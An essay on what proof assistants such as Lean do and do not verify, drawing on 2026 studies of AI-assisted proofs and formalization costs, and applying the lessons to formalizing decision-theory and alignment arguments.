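Hostile review is now easy to get, since anyone can ask several AI systems to look for errors. Enomoto (2026), in *An Equidistribution Conjecture for Quotient-Closed and Submodule-Closed Subcategories*, describes in detail what such reviews can miss. Enomoto worked on a problem in algebra with several models from OpenAI and Anthropic. One of the models proposed the conjecture that two kinds of collections of algebraic objects are equally numerous at every size. The models also found most of the proofs and repeatedly reviewed the manuscript.

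On July 31, Enomoto asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol to translate the paper into Lean. By the next day, the work had revealed gaps in the arguments for collections of sizes three and four that several independent AI reviews had missed. The model repaired both arguments and continued working until August 7. Checking the Lean version against the paper on August 9 turned up another problem. In two of its branches, the main theorem depended on extra hypotheses that nobody had derived from the paper's assumptions. Lean had accepted those branches because a theorem's statement can include any hypothesis. Removing the extra hypotheses took until August 10.

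Enomoto concludes that informal agreement among AI systems "is not a certificate of correctness". This seems right, and it applies equally to people. GPT-5.6-Sol produced the faulty argument for size four, yet it could repair both arguments once the formalization exposed the gaps. The strictness of the checker therefore seems to have mattered more than the reviewer's ability.

### What the checker does not check

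A proof assistant can verify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what somebody intended. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) gives a small example in which an AI system translates "3/2 = 1.5" into Lean without specifying the kind of number. Lean treats 3 and 2 as whole numbers, for which division drops the remainder, so the translation can become "3/2 = 1". Lean accepts a proof of this because it is true of whole-number division. Other common errors include missing assumptions, definitions that differ from the intended ones, and a goal replaced with an easier one.

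A statement can also be true only because its conditions are never met. Li's expected utility theorem, which covers only agents that are indifferent between everything, comes close to this. The twin prisoner's dilemma provides a purer case. Suppose someone writes the functional agent as a program that cooperates and then tries to formalize her thought about defecting. Lean will accept a proof of either of these statements:

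```
output = defect → payoff = 1000
output = defect → payoff = 5000000
```

As in the five-and-ten problem, both conditionals are true only because the program's output is not "defect". The first looks like a faithful translation of the agent's reasoning, and a reviewer who saw only that line and knew it had passed Lean's checks might conclude that the missing capacity had been found. A simple precaution is to try to prove something absurd from the same condition. For a set of axioms, one can use a model finder, a program that searches for small examples in which all the axioms hold. No such example exists for Gödel's original axioms.

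Lean also lets people complete a proof without supplying a missing capacity. A formalizer who reaches the missing step in functional decision theory can declare a graph G as a variable and prove that, for every graph with an arrow from the agent's function to the prediction, the agent takes one box. Lean has a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on. Benzmüller (2026), in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, ran it on every theorem in his study, which confirmed that Scott's version needs only one assumption about how possible worlds relate. The command usefully automates part of the input check. But a variable such as G is part of the theorem's statement and doesn't appear on the list, so someone still has to compare the statement with the story and notice that the agent had no graph.

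The list of assumptions may also depend on who wrote it. *AutoAssumption* (Sadalski, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used AI systems to turn 89 published algorithms for running language models efficiently into Lean proofs with explicit assumptions. Five of the algorithms had been claimed, without proof, to reproduce a model's output exactly, and the new proofs established that they do. Yet Sadalski and colleagues warn that their assumptions are "not canonical", because a second formalization could divide the same algorithm differently and still prove the same result. They haven't measured how much the lists would vary.

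They at least had the algorithms' code, which they treated as the authority on what each algorithm does, and they tested that their proofs covered every line of it. Prose arguments about agents have nothing comparable to check a formalization against. A participant in one alignment forum suggested formalizing the main argument for every current alignment proposal and putting the assumptions in a table, so that people could compare how plausible they are. More than one team should do this, because two teams might well produce different tables, and the differences would show where the prose was ambiguous.

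### What it costs now

Machine time is no longer much of an obstacle. Enomoto's paper is about 60 pages long and the Lean version took 11 days, or less than five hours a page. OpenAI's agents worked on a much larger scale to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth external force. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that about ten thousand agents took 88 hours to find the proof, which fills a 166-page report, and that formalizing and checking it took another 17. It cites an outside estimate that a customer would have paid several million to about ten million dollars for the whole run.

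Arguments about agents are much smaller. Benzmüller's Lean version of the Gödel study covers thirty modules in fewer than 1,900 lines, and ordinary automated provers can prove 232 of its 294 theorems within a minute each on a single processor core. An AI system would probably need a few hours to write the Lean version of a typical argument from this literature, or a day if it needed several attempts.

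Human reading is the larger burden. The Gödel study has 548 statements, or about 18 per module. If each of the twelve arguments counted earlier also needed 18, a reviewer who spent ten minutes comparing each statement with the prose would need three hours per argument and about a week for all twelve. Ten minutes may be too little, since Browning and colleagues reviewed all their statements by hand and still got 11 of 50 wrong. At an hour per statement, the review would take between five and six weeks. Many researchers have spent longer than that on a single one of these arguments.

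Software can reduce the reading, but probably not by much for alignment arguments. Yanahama and Sannai's tool picks out the definitions and statements that can affect what a theorem means and skips those that matter only to its proof. For one theorem about Brownian motion, this leaves 14 of 227 items to read. In a cryptography project that consists mostly of definitions, the tool removes only 27% of the items on average. Alignment arguments are more like the cryptography project, because their proofs tend to be short and most of the disagreement is about definitions.

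Gusev and Bernal Neira found the same imbalance in their own experiment. Within weeks, AI agents produced notes, papers and formal proofs that the two researchers expect to spend months reviewing. None of these estimates includes the time people need to agree on what an argument meant. An AI system can write the code around a counterlogical in an afternoon, but someone still has to decide how to define the counterlogical itself.
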